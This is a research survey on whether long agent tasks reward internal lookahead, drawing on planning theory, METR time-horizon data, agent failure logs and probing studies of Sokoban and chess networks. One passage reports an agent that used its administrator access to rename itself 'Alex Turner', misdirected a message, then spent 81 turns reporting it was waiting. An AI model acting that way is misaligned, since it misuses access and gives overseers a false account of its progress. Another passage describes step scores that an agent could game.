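A task without dead ends can still require looking far ahead. In a version of the Blocks World, a robot arm has to move a tall stack of blocks onto a new base without changing its order. It can undo every move, but it must first take the whole stack apart, and the score gets worse while it does so. The taller the stack, the further ahead the program has to look. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle has neither dead ends nor local minima under this score, but the stretches where the score stays flat grow exponentially with the number of discs. Being able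 to undo moves is therefore not enough for an agent to solve a task greedily, one step at a time. The agent also needs a score that improves as it makes progress.

### How much planning the score contains

One problem with using these results to support the local-rules view is that calculating the exact score is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient general method. FF efficiently calculates an approximation, and Hoffmann proved that the approximation flags exactly the same dead ends. He also tested it on random states from the 13 domains where the exact score has no local minima. In 11 of them, the approximation almost never created a region from which the score had to get worse before the program could reach the goal.

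But FF gets its approximate score by making a plan for the easier world. A network that calculated the same score inside a forward pass would be doing a simplified kind of planning at every step, even if it then chose greedily. These results therefore show that a long puzzle may need little lookahead in the real world once the program has planned in the easier one, but not that a local rule would do as well.

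A much cruder score is the number of goals not yet achieved, such as packages still to deliver, which takes no planning to compute. Hoffmann points out that the same 12 domains also have a fixed limit on lookahead under this score, although he considers the match a coincidence. The limits are larger, however. In Logistics, the program may have to look 12 steps ahead, because delivering one more package can take four steps within the first city, four for the flight and four within the second city. With the better score, it had to look only two steps ahead. Similarly, a count of failing tests can guide a coding agent through a long task as long as the gaps between improvements stay short.

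An experienced agent could also cross those gaps by following a rule. An agent that has learned the routine "drive to the package, load it, drive to the airport, unload it" doesn't have to compare 12-step plans. Whether a network can store enough routines for puzzles of any size is a separate question about the size of the network.

### What a network of fixed size can do

In *What Planning Problems Can A Relational Neural Network Solve?*, Mao, Lozano-Pérez and colleagues (2023) studied the finished policy directly. A relational neural network applies the same learned weights to any number of objects, so a network trained on puzzles with ten blocks can also run on a puzzle with 50. They asked how much the network must grow with the number of objects to keep choosing good actions. They measured its *depth*, the number of layers, and its *breadth*, roughly the number of objects it has to consider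 jointly.

The method works backwards from the goal. Suppose a robot has to clear block B, with block A on top of it. The robot has to lift A, so A must be clear and the robot's hand must be empty. Each of these conditions becomes a subgoal with conditions of its own. The network needs more breadth if many finished subgoals must stay true while the robot works on the next one.

In some puzzles, a simple test of the current state is enough to pick the right action and subgoal order. The network can then follow a single chain of subgoals through its layers without comparing alternatives. When no such test exists, the general construction carries many alternative sets of subgoals from layer to layer, which is a form of internal search.

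| Puzzle, with a single goal | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper: a robot carries balls between rooms | Fixed | Fixed |
| Blocks World | Fixed | Grows with the pile |
| Logistics | Fixed | Grows with the route |
| Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle | Grows | Grows |

Gripper is easiest because the robot can go straight from any room to any other, so it never has to find a route. In Blocks World, the network needs depth to trace the pile from the target block up to the top. It doesn't need that depth if the input also lists which blocks are above which others, directly or indirectly, because one rule can then find the top block by picking the one that is above the target and has nothing on it.

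Mao and colleagues then trained networks on small puzzles and tested them on larger ones. In a simplified Logistics puzzle, a network with three layers solved every test with ten cities, but only 30% of those with 30 cities and 23% with 50. A network whose number of layers grew with the map solved every test at all three sizes. The roads in these puzzles mostly ran one way, so a truck that took a wrong turn often couldn't come back.

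In Blocks World, by contrast, the three-layer network still cleared the target block every time, even with 50 blocks. It took an average of 15.7 moves, while the deeper network took 3.5. Putting free blocks on the table until the target is clear always works, so extra depth only makes the solution shorter. This simple rule earns the full reward if training only rewards the robot for finishing, but the deeper network earns more if training also penalizes each move. Two companies could therefore train on identical tasks and put quite different amounts of pressure on their agents to look ahead.

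### Why limited space is hard

A table with unlimited room makes Blocks World easy, because it doesn't matter where the robot puts a block down. But in Sokoban, each box has to go somewhere on a crowded floor, and its position determines which other boxes the player can still move. When several boxes block the way, no simple rule gives the order in which to move them. The player can't treat the subgoals separately, because the next one may need the same square.

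A small inventory causes similar trouble. If a robot can carry two tools, picking up a third means leaving one behind, and the right one to leave depends on jobs that may be many steps away. Mao and colleagues conclude that a small policy may not exist when free space or carrying capacity is limited. Hoffmann's fuel example, which he reached by a completely different method, fits the same pattern. In each case, an action that looks useful now uses up something a later action will need.

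Even so, training on Sokoban need not produce internal search. Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, and computer scientists believe that no efficient method solves every problem in that class. Even a network that searched internally would fail on the hardest rooms, because it can only do a limited amount of computation per move. Training can only reward better play on the rooms in the training set, and learned rules for spotting trouble may be enough for that.

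### Why the worst case is a poor guide

Wang and colleagues prove that greedy choice on a fixed score can do arbitrarily badly, which seems to contradict the more encouraging results. Their proof needs only two branches, one where the higher-scoring action leads to a state where nothing more happens, and one where the other action leads to a large reward one step later.

Keeping several options open doesn't help. Beam search keeps the best few partial plans at each step, say the best eight. Wang and colleagues defeat it by adding nine decoys that all score higher than the right action. They also defeat lookahead of any fixed depth, by placing each reward just beyond it. In a task of $H$ steps (here $H$ is the task's length), an agent that looks $k$ steps ahead can miss

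$$\left\lfloor \frac{H-1}{k+1} \right\rfloor$$

rewards of the maximum size. With 100 steps and a lookahead of four, it misses 19. So if this argument rules out local rules, it also rules out any planner that can't look all the way to the end.

Both constructions are easy for an agent that learns its scores from outcomes. In the two-branch environment, trying each action once shows which is better, so the effective horizon is 1, the lowest possible value. The environment with rewards just beyond the lookahead is also easy for an agent that acts greedily on the values of random play. Wang and colleagues' limited planner treats everything past its horizon as worth nothing, but random play continues to the end and collects the reward.

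Learned values also have a worst case. Laidlaw and colleagues describe a task in which one first action gives an immediate reward of ¾, while a single exact sequence of $T$ actions gives a reward of 1 at the end. Starting from random play, an agent can't find the better option unless it looks ahead over the whole task. This is the two-door trap again, but the rewards are so close that leaving even one choice to chance makes the long route look worse.

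Such a task combines a safe early payoff with a long sequence that allows no mistakes and gives no partial credit. A better base policy or any chance to recover from an error makes it easier. The theorem shows that such tasks exist, but not how often people want one done. Milder versions aren't rare, though. The greedy choice failed in 51 of the 155 games, and 6 of Hoffmann's 30 domains had dead ends that the score didn't flag.

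The most extreme traps are also unlikely to produce planners, because an agent that never finds the long sequence learns to take the ¾. The tasks most likely to select for planning are therefore in the middle, where greedy choices regularly lose reward but the agent can still find better ones.

### Learning a task and carrying it out

The effective horizon measures how hard a task is to learn by exploration. Its main limit is that it doesn't measure how much computation the finished policy needs, and the two can be very different.

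For example, a lock might have a 20-digit code and give no hint until all the digits are correct. Its effective horizon is about 20, and finding the code by trial and error is hopeless. But an agent that already knows the code only has to enter the 20 digits, which takes no search.

A chess exercise might show a new position at every step and give a reward of 1 for naming the best move. The reward is immediate and an answer has no effect on the next position, so the effective horizon stays small however many positions there are. Yet a network that does well on positions it has never seen must be very good at chess, and it may well have to search to find the best move. The exercise could therefore select strongly for internal search despite its short effective horizon.

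The box puzzle shows the same gap. If the player is rewarded only for solving the room within a time limit, always choosing the move with the highest exact value under random play is optimal, because a push that makes the room unsolvable has a value of zero. But memorised pushes don't help in a new room, where the network has to work out whether a solution still exists. That may take as much computation as planning the solution.

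Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge part of this limit. They chose deterministic games partly because an agent can solve one by learning a sequence of actions, which let them avoid the question of how a network generalises to new situations. Their follow-up with unpredictable games requires some generalisation, but only within one game at a time. A company that trains an agent on thousands of different programs needs it to handle programs it has never seen. If the training tasks have short effective horizons, the agent can learn each one without much lookahead during training, but the network might still search inside every forward pass to find a good next edit.

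## How much lookahead today's agent tasks reward

Researchers can calculate how much lookahead a small game needs by listing all its states, but nobody can do that for a large program or a company's documents. For the tasks that agents now train on, the evidence comes from how long a task agents can finish, how they fail, and what changes when experimenters make them plan more or less.

### What METR's time horizon measures

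The best-known measure of task length comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent's 50% time horizon is the time a human expert would need for tasks that METR expects the agent to complete with 50% probability. Agents are typically several times faster than people when they succeed, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours.

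METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of its tasks as quickly as they can, then averages the times of those who succeed. Agents attempt the same tasks with the same instructions, usually six times each, and a program scores the results. METR then fits a curve for each agent:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t.$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person $t$ minutes, $\alpha$ is higher for more capable agents, and $\beta$ is how much the log-odds of success fall each time task length doubles. The chance is 50% when the right-hand side is zero, so the time horizon is $2^{\alpha/\beta}$ minutes. If $\beta$ were 0.7, for example, an agent with a two-hour horizon would succeed on about 80% of 30-minute tasks.

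This formula doesn't account for how far ahead the agent has to look. An eight-hour debugging task in which each test run shows what to fix next counts the same as an eight-hour puzzle that a bad second move can make unsolvable.

METR excludes work that is long only because there is a lot of it. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. METR's typical multi-hour task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. This is similar to the payments upgrade described earlier, so METR's rule selects for tasks that need memory, but it is much less clear that it selects for tasks that need lookahead.

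METR observes that agents are faster than people partly because they often write code in one go, where a person would write some, test it and write some more. This fits the local-rules view less well, because an agent working this way isn't relying on feedback while it writes. It might be recalling a familiar solution or working out how the parts will fit together, and the time horizon doesn't distinguish between the two.

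### Tasks of the same length

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) suggested that agents often struggle more with stringing actions together than with single steps. Small random errors that add up over hundreds of steps could cause this even if the tasks require no planning.

But if random slips caused most failures, an agent would usually pass some runs of a task and fail others. METR found that a GPT-5 agent with a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes had mixed results on only a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on another third and failed every time on the rest.

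*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyses METR's data, where the same pattern appears across 26 AI systems. In 83% of system-task pairs, every run had the same result. The figure would be about 60% if the runs were independent and only the task's length affected the chance of success. So whether an agent can do a task depends a lot on something about the task other than its length. That could be a decision that needs lookahead, but it could also be a library the agent doesn't know or a confusing instruction.

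*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) uses METR's runs to study an agent's *hazard*, the chance that it goes wrong at a given point in a task if it has done well up to then. Repeated runs of the same task can identify the hazard under certain assumptions, but time-horizon curves can't. An agent that passes half its runs on two-hour tasks might have an even chance on every task, or it might always solve half the tasks and never solve the others, and the curve would be the same. If agents' early choices caused problems later, you might expect the hazard to rise as a task goes on, but a falling curve doesn't show that it does.

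### How human time converts to difficulty

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, who are statisticians at Berkeley, tested this on METR's 228 tasks by replacing the straight line with a flexible one:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta f(\log_2 t).$$

The function $f$ converts the time a task takes a human into its difficulty for an AI. It can curve but can't decrease, and it is the same for all systems. It was estimated together with each system's ability, and the predictions were then checked on families of tasks left out of the fit. The resulting models did better than the straight line on all twelve accuracy measures.

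The estimated $f$ is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Across the flat range, tasks get fifteen times longer but hardly any more difficult. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This may be because much of the extra time for tasks in this range goes on reading and typing, which take an agent very little time.

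Nguyen and Fithian also compared METR's original time horizons with their own estimates of each system's general ability, which they hadn't converted into hours. After rescaling, METR's horizons were almost identical to these estimates, and closer to them than to the corrected horizons. METR's plot may therefore track general skill at software tasks more closely than it tracks the length of work an agent can sustain. That would make it weaker evidence about what long tasks in particular demand.

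The time a task takes humans is a good overall predictor of difficulty on METR's software tasks. It is a worse predictor elsewhere. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own finding of a low correlation for video understanding, and another group's similar result for a broad range of economically relevant work. They also warn that the relationship may not hold for tasks longer than the current maximum of about 30 hours, where difficulty could level off again or rise steeply.

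The human times are uncertain too. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid measurement and used an expert's estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) added the uncertainty in human times to the analysis, and the horizons' doubling rate changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The growth in time horizons is therefore better established than any one system's horizon.

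### The November 2026 update

By May 2026, METR's tasks were nearly too easy to measure what agents could do, and METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. On 20 November it published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the length of task the best models can complete now doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold each year. Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

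The update added tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones, and some that are more open-ended. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

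Reinforcement learning has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. It is harder to use where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. The local-rules view predicts roughly this pattern, because both training and the finished agent do best where feedback is quick and clear.

But when these agents score philosophical arguments badly, the cause is the lack of a good standard for telling strong arguments from weak ones, not a lack of lookahead. Scoring an argument does not take a long series of actions, so searching 50 moves ahead would not help, and a planner would need the same standard. Designing a test is closer to the kind of task that rewards foresight, since a flaw in the design may not show until somebody runs it.

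METR's older tasks were also tidier than most work. They were self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks and when people judged the whole result. The week-long horizon is therefore good evidence that agents can keep going for a long time when they can check their work, but much weaker evidence that they can make decisions whose results they won't see for a week.

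### Steps taken and decisions that matter

Counting an agent's actions is another way to measure length, but it can be just as misleading. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes the log of an agent at a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was stored, copy the code and start a server. The agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator. Instead of finding Alex, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and sent its question to a different colleague. It spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

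The run lasted 22 minutes and contained 98 actions, of which only two changed anything outside the agent: the new account name and the misdirected message. Both were mistakes. To avoid them, the agent needed to search the staff directory, check whom it was writing to, and then notice that no answer was coming, none of which required looking 98 steps ahead.

This was a single failed run, so two in 98 may not be a typical ratio. But it shows how an agent can make a run long by doing the task badly. Wang, Wen and colleagues distinguish the length a task requires from the length of an actual run, because repeated failures can turn a task that needs twenty operations into a run of eighty. They also mention Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business whose runs exceed 20 million tokens although the individual decisions are simple. Every model tested had some runs that went off course through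 misread delivery schedules, forgotten orders or repeated loops.

They also had a language model read the full logs of 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. The model recorded where each run first went wrong, when the failure became visible, and whether anything in the log contradicted the mistake. The first mistake typically came 18% of the way through the run, and the failure typically became visible another 67% of the run later.

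An early mistake with late consequences looks like the box in the doorway, and it is the best support for the planner view in these logs. But in 72% of the 95 runs, the log contained evidence against the mistaken belief before the failure, and in 88% of those, or about 60 runs, no agent acted on it. An agent with the rule "if a result contradicts what you believe, check the belief" might have saved some of these runs without comparing any plans.

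Returning the agent to its state just before the mistake would have fixed the problem in only 35 runs. In 56, the mistake came from a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. So being able to undo a step, which the local-rules view relies on, helps only if the agent then does something different. The payments agent did this when it restored the old code and tried a narrower fix.

All of these runs failed, so they provide little evidence of how often agents succeed by local rules. Most were short, with a median of 33 steps in one group and 9 in another, and most came from systems answering research questions. Some failures had nothing to do with decisions. In 26 of the 58 failed runs in one part of the original collection, a content filter stopped the agent in charge, and the surrounding software then produced a final answer that no agent had written.

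### Training on short tasks

On the local-rules view, long tasks mostly repeat the same kinds of decision, so an agent should be able to learn them from short ones. *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) reports that models trained on short versions of a task could also handle longer versions with the same decision rules.

The condition that the rules stay the same is important. In Logistics, a plan for five thousand packages uses the same kinds of decisions as a plan for five, but rebuilding a tall stack in the Blocks World puzzle requires looking further ahead with every extra block. The experiment shows that greater length alone doesn't necessarily require a new skill, but not whether a programmer's or an accountant's work is more like Logistics or this Blocks World puzzle.

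Long tasks can also be made by joining short ones. In *h1*, Motwani and colleagues (2025) chained school mathematics problems so that later ones depended on earlier answers. They rewarded a model only for the final answer and lengthened the chains as it improved. This training raised accuracy on harder mathematics tests by up to a factor of 2.06.

A model gets reward far more often when training starts with short chains. If it solves each problem half the time, it will get a ten-problem chain right only about once in 1,024 attempts, which leaves it almost no reward to learn from. Once it can do short chains reliably, it can succeed at slightly longer ones often enough to learn from them. Motwani and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, increasing the length gradually takes exponentially fewer attempts than training at full length from the start.

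These chains of problems reward accuracy and keeping track of results. The model doesn't have to choose between routes, because each problem has one correct answer and the order is fixed. The chains are therefore a good example of a long task that an agent can do one step at a time, although solving an individual problem may involve some search. They don't show that the same training would teach an agent to give up something now for a benefit 50 steps later.

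### Planning before every action

Another way to test whether planning helps is to vary how often an agent does it. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri and colleagues (2025) varied how often language-model agents wrote a plan in long tasks, including Crafter, a survival game in which the player gathers materials and makes tools. The agents did better when they planned some of the time than when they planned before every action or never planned.

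Constant planning could do harm. Suppose an agent in the game decides to collect wood, and two steps later writes a new plan that begins with looking for stone. Both plans may be sensible, but an agent that keeps switching between them ends up with neither wood nor stone. Each new plan is also another chance to make a mistake about the game.

Paglieri and colleagues then trained agents to decide when to plan, first on synthetic examples and then by reinforcement learning in the game. These agents learned from fewer attempts and reached complex goals more often. Reinforcement learning therefore rewarded agents for planning when a new plan was useful and otherwise following the current one, rather than for planning as much as possible.

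This supports the local-rules view for most individual steps, but not for whole tasks, since agents that never planned also did worse. Because the plans were written, the experiment can't show how much comparison went on inside the network at each step. An agent might write no plan because it had a good rule, or because it could work out the next few moves internally.

### Where greedy choices fail

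The strongest experimental evidence that lookahead matters for language-model agents comes from questions that need only a few steps. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang and colleagues prove how badly greedy choice can do and also test it on knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between things, such as from a book to its author and from the author to a birthplace. To find which river runs through the birthplace of a book's author, an agent has to follow the right links in the right order, and a link that sounds relevant to rivers may lead nowhere.

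Each question came with a part of the graph guaranteed to contain a path to the answer, which made the test easier. The agents used the same language models and differed only in how they chose links. The single-step agent took the link that looked best. Beam search kept several paths but ranked them the same way. The lookahead agent simulated a little of what would follow. The fourth method, FLARE, builds a tree of possible paths, three steps deep by default. It asks a language model to judge how the paths turn out, uses those judgments to choose the next link, and plans again after each move.

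The accuracies below are averages over two agent designs and four language models, including GPT-4o and a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The last two columns pool results across datasets.

| Method | CWQ questions | WebQSP questions | GrailQA questions | Fell for a trap at the first step | Recovered after first error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 59.8% | 78.2% | 76.5% | 55.6% | 5.4% |
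| Beam search | 63.3% | 81.8% | 79.0% | 71.9% | 11.4% |
| Lookahead | 66.5% | 84.7% | 81.6% | 23.6% | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 71.8% | 89.9% | 87.8% | 17.8% | 29.7% |

FLARE beat single-step choice by more than 11 percentage points on every set of questions. In one agent design, the small Llama model with FLARE answered 85.6% of the WebQSP questions, while GPT-4o choosing one step at a time answered 78.3%. When Wang and colleagues sorted the questions by how many steps they required, accuracy fell quickly with more steps for single-step choice and more slowly for the lookahead agent.

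The traps in the table are first steps that Wang and colleagues picked out because they score well but lead to a worse part of the graph. When they forced every agent to take a trap, all of them failed. When they forced every agent to take a correct first step, the methods performed equally well, so choosing the best-looking link was as good as looking ahead. This second result supports the local-rules view more than the rest of the paper does, because it suggests that lookahead mattered mostly for the first step.

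The greedy agents also used a language model to pick the link that looked best, and that model hadn't been trained on the outcomes of these searches. Wang and colleagues' results in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, suggest that training can make up much of the difference. ReAct, an agent that reasons before each action but doesn't simulate outcomes, succeeded 61.3% of the time on its own and 77.8% with FLARE added. An agent that was trained by reinforcement learning and wrote out its thinking succeeded 77.4% of the time.

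The trained agent did about as well as an agent with a separate planning program. It may have learned better rules, or learned to consider future steps in its written thinking. Wang and colleagues classify it as doing some lookahead. But better rules could also explain the result, so a failure of untrained greedy choice isn't evidence that training must produce a learned planner.

### When practised skills don't combine

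*The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning* (2026) gives a different reason to doubt that short tasks are enough. Its models were trained on the component skills of a longer task, but they couldn't combine them until their training included some long trajectories, which are records of a task from start to finish.

This needn't contradict the transfer from short versions to long ones. A model that can make a decision has most of what it needs for a longer task that repeats it, but in a task that joins different skills, the model also has to switch between them at the right time. For example, an agent might have learned to find a bug, edit a file and write a test, but never have practised going back to look for a second bug when the new test fails.

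A model could learn those transitions as further local rules, such as "after a failed test, return to the error". The transitions could also require foresight, if how the agent does the first part limits what it can do in the last. The need for long examples is consistent with both. But it means that training on separate short skills may not be enough, so a company has a reason to include complete long tasks even if it doesn't want its agents to plan further ahead.

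Experiments with games, arithmetic chains and ready-made graphs can show that an effect is possible, because the experimenters know which decisions the task needs. The exact numbers probably won't carry over to current agents, which are much larger than an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and were pretrained on many accounts of people finishing long pieces of work. A large model may therefore need fewer long examples to combine its skills, and may fall into fewer traps because it recognises more of them. The difference between a longer task and a deeper one is more likely to carry over, because it depends on the task rather than the model's size.

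### Rewarding each step

What agents learn from long tasks also depends on how developers assign rewards. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,547 papers on agents that do long tasks and finds that a single reward or pass mark at the end becomes less informative as tasks get longer. Researchers have responded by producing feedback on individual steps. Some train *process reward models*, which score the intermediate steps of an attempt, and others try to estimate how much each action contributed to the final result.

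Rewarding intermediate steps makes training more local. A coding agent that gets credit for opening the right file can learn that this was a good move without waiting for the result of a 300-step attempt. This shortens the effective horizon, because somebody else has already done the lookahead and put the result into the score. The planner view's argument from delayed reward is then much weaker, because developers are shortening the delay just as the tasks get longer.

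The remaining pressure for internal search depends on what the step scores measure. If they measure visible progress, such as the number of passing tests, an agent will learn to avoid redesigns that break tests at first, even ones the program needs. If the scores instead estimate the chance of eventual success, the agent gets credit for a good redesign straight away. But it then has to recognise good redesigns in programs it has never seen, and internal search could be one way to do that, as with the chess exercise that gives a reward after every move.

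Chen and colleagues also note that developers may train and evaluate agents with step scores that share assumptions about what counts as progress. An agent that had learned to avoid every redesign would score well in both training and evaluation, and developers would discover the problem only when someone judged the finished program.

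## Evidence of search inside trained networks

Behaviour alone can't distinguish a planner from a good set of rules, so researchers have to examine a network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. So far they have done this for a few games and some fairly simple language tasks.

### Representing, steering and comparing

Studies in this area use the word "planning" for findings of very different strength. The weakest is that a network *represents* a future outcome, meaning that researchers can predict from its activations what it will do several steps later. They usually do this with a *probe*, a small model trained to predict some fact from the activations. A probe can succeed even if the network doesn't plan. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, whose future outputs are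 easy to predict even though it only follows a rule.

A network's representation of a future outcome is stronger evidence of search if it affects what the network does now. Researchers test this by altering the representation and checking whether the network acts differently. Even if it does, the network might have prepared for one outcome without considering any others. Internal search also requires comparing several candidates by their consequences.

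### A Sokoban agent that plans

The best evidence of comparison comes from Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle whose crowded levels are too hard for small policies. *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez et al., 2019) introduced a "model-free" agent, meaning one with no built-in model of its environment and no built-in planner. It learned from reward alone, yet it was very good at Sokoban and improved further when it had extra time to compute before moving. That looks like planning, but complicated learned rules might have produced the same behaviour.

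In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained an agent of this type for 250 million steps and then examined its activations. The puzzles had four boxes and four targets on an 8×8 grid. The network has three layers of memory, each holding 32 numbers for every square of the grid, and it updates this memory three times before each move.

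Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict two things about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never. A probe given only the 32 numbers for a square did far better than one given the raw board. The first probe had just 160 parameters, so it probably couldn't have worked out the answers by itself. When they drew the answers as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, with an occasional gap.

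To test whether these routes controlled the agent, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which it could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally takes the short route. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction to the square where the long route began. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added patterns of similar size from untrained probes.

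| Layer altered | Long walk | Long walk, control | Long push | Long push, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The represented routes therefore steer the agent over a whole episode. Changes in the arrows are evidence that it also compares routes. In some levels one route grew forward from a box while another grew backward from a target, which resembles a standard method called *bidirectional search*. The network often extended several routes at once. In one level it started with a blocked direct route, then switched to a longer one. In another it changed which target a box would go to.

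Extra time improved the agent's plans. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for its first five steps, which gave it 15 more memory updates, the probes predicted its later moves more accurately. Among copies of the network saved throughout the first 50 million steps of training, those whose plans the probes decoded most accurately also tended to solve the most additional levels when given extra time before moving.

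This agent meets the definition of a learned planner better than any other network discussed here. The evidence is weakest for evaluation, because only individual examples show the agent rejecting bad plans. The agent might extend routes and erase the blocked parts without ever holding two complete plans and choosing between them. But it formed plans in levels with extra boxes and in levels where walls appeared or disappeared, so it could find new routes in situations unlike its training.

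The agent's design probably helped it learn to plan. Its memory is laid out like the board, and its repeated updates suit a search that spreads from square to square. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a more standard network playing Sokoban, and in an agent like the original one playing a simplified Pac-Man. They leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

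### Looking ahead in chess

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network from the chess program Leela Chess Zero with tree search switched off. The network has 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It picks each move in a single forward pass but still reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

Jenner and colleagues selected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker version doesn't. Each has one best line, consisting of the player's first move, the opponent's reply, the player's second move and sometimes more. They ran the network on a slightly altered board and copied its activations for a single square into a run on the real board. Doing this in a middle layer for the square where the player's second move would land reduced the odds of the correct first move, on average, by enough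 to take a 50% probability down to 13%. The most important of the unrelated squares would have taken it only to about 37%.

They also found a component that carries information from that later square to the square of the immediate move. Setting a single number in it to zero cut a 50% probability to 18% or less in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A probe predicted the player's next move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained network.

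So the network represents a future move, and that representation influences its present move. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares different lines, which they say one might call search. Cruz (2025) examined that question in the same network in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, using 609 puzzles to analyse alternative moves. Disturbing the squares in one line often led the network to play the other. A network that compares lines would do this, but so might one that recognises two familiar patterns and follows the stronger one. Cruz also found traces of moves up to the seventh in a line, counting both players' moves, but a probe could read the seventh only poorly.

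The network may play a different move even when it has looked ahead correctly. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. Its final output solved 88.6% of 10,000 puzzles. In many of the puzzles it failed, stopping at a middle layer would have given the right move, but the last layers switched to a wrong one. They collected 8,648 such cases from a larger set and found the same signs of lookahead that Jenner and colleagues had described.

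Most of these puzzles called for a sacrifice, but the network usually played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues found that its late layers increasingly favour safe positions. When they reduced the network's sensitivity to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong in this way, which shows that a learned preference for safety overrode the lookahead. Finding search inside a network is therefore not enough to predict what it will do, and a network may be able to compute plans it rarely acts on.

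Leela's network learned to look ahead without delayed rewards or long episodes, which matters for the dispute about long tasks. It was trained to match the results of a programmed tree search run by an earlier model, so each training example immediately gave it the moves that a search had favoured in one position. This training resembles the chess exercise described earlier.

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes another strong chess network that plays without a programmed search. According to Jenner and colleagues and to Sandmann and colleagues, the network learned from the evaluations of Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, and is about as strong as Leela's. It could be using excellent rules learned from Stockfish, or it could be looking ahead internally as Leela's network does. Its playing strength is not enough to tell which.

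### When a programmed planner helps

*On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) measured how much agents gain from a planner that programmers built in. The study used MuZero, a DeepMind agent that learns a model of its environment and runs a tree search on it. The eight test tasks included Sokoban, Go on a small board, Atari games and simulated robot control.

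MuZero uses search to compute its network's training targets and to choose actions during both training and testing. Hamrick and colleagues switched these uses on and off. In the table, 0% is the score of an untrained network and 100% is the score of the full agent.

| Where MuZero used deep search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (one step of lookahead for learning) | 46.7% |
| Working out what to learn | 68.5% |
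| Choosing actions during training | 66.7% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both, and choosing actions when tested | 100% |

Most of the benefit of search came during training. The trained network still got about 90% of the full score when it acted without search. Only Go and Acrobot, a task that involves swinging up a jointed pendulum, gained strongly from search at test time. Shallow search was often enough for training. Agents trained with trees only two steps deep still learned to play reasonably well, even in Sokoban and Go.

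These findings fit the idea that training can store the results of search as local rules. They are also compatible with internal search, because Hamrick and colleagues didn't look inside the networks. MuZero's network solved Sokoban nearly as well without the programmed search. Given the work by Bush and colleagues, one possible explanation is that the network had learned to do some planning itself.

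Another of their experiments bears on the claim that search adapts quickly to new situations. They trained agents on up to 100 mazes in a simplified Pac-Man and tested them on mazes of a different kind. Searching with a perfect simulator raised scores somewhat, but they levelled off far below what training on those mazes would have achieved. The search still relied on the network's estimates of which positions were good, and these estimates were unreliable in unfamiliar mazes. A learned planner could have the same weakness, so variety may favour search less than the 2019 toy model suggests.

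### Language models

Hanna and Ameisen count a language model's representation of a future word as a plan only if it both causes the model to write that word and shapes the words leading up to it. They tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

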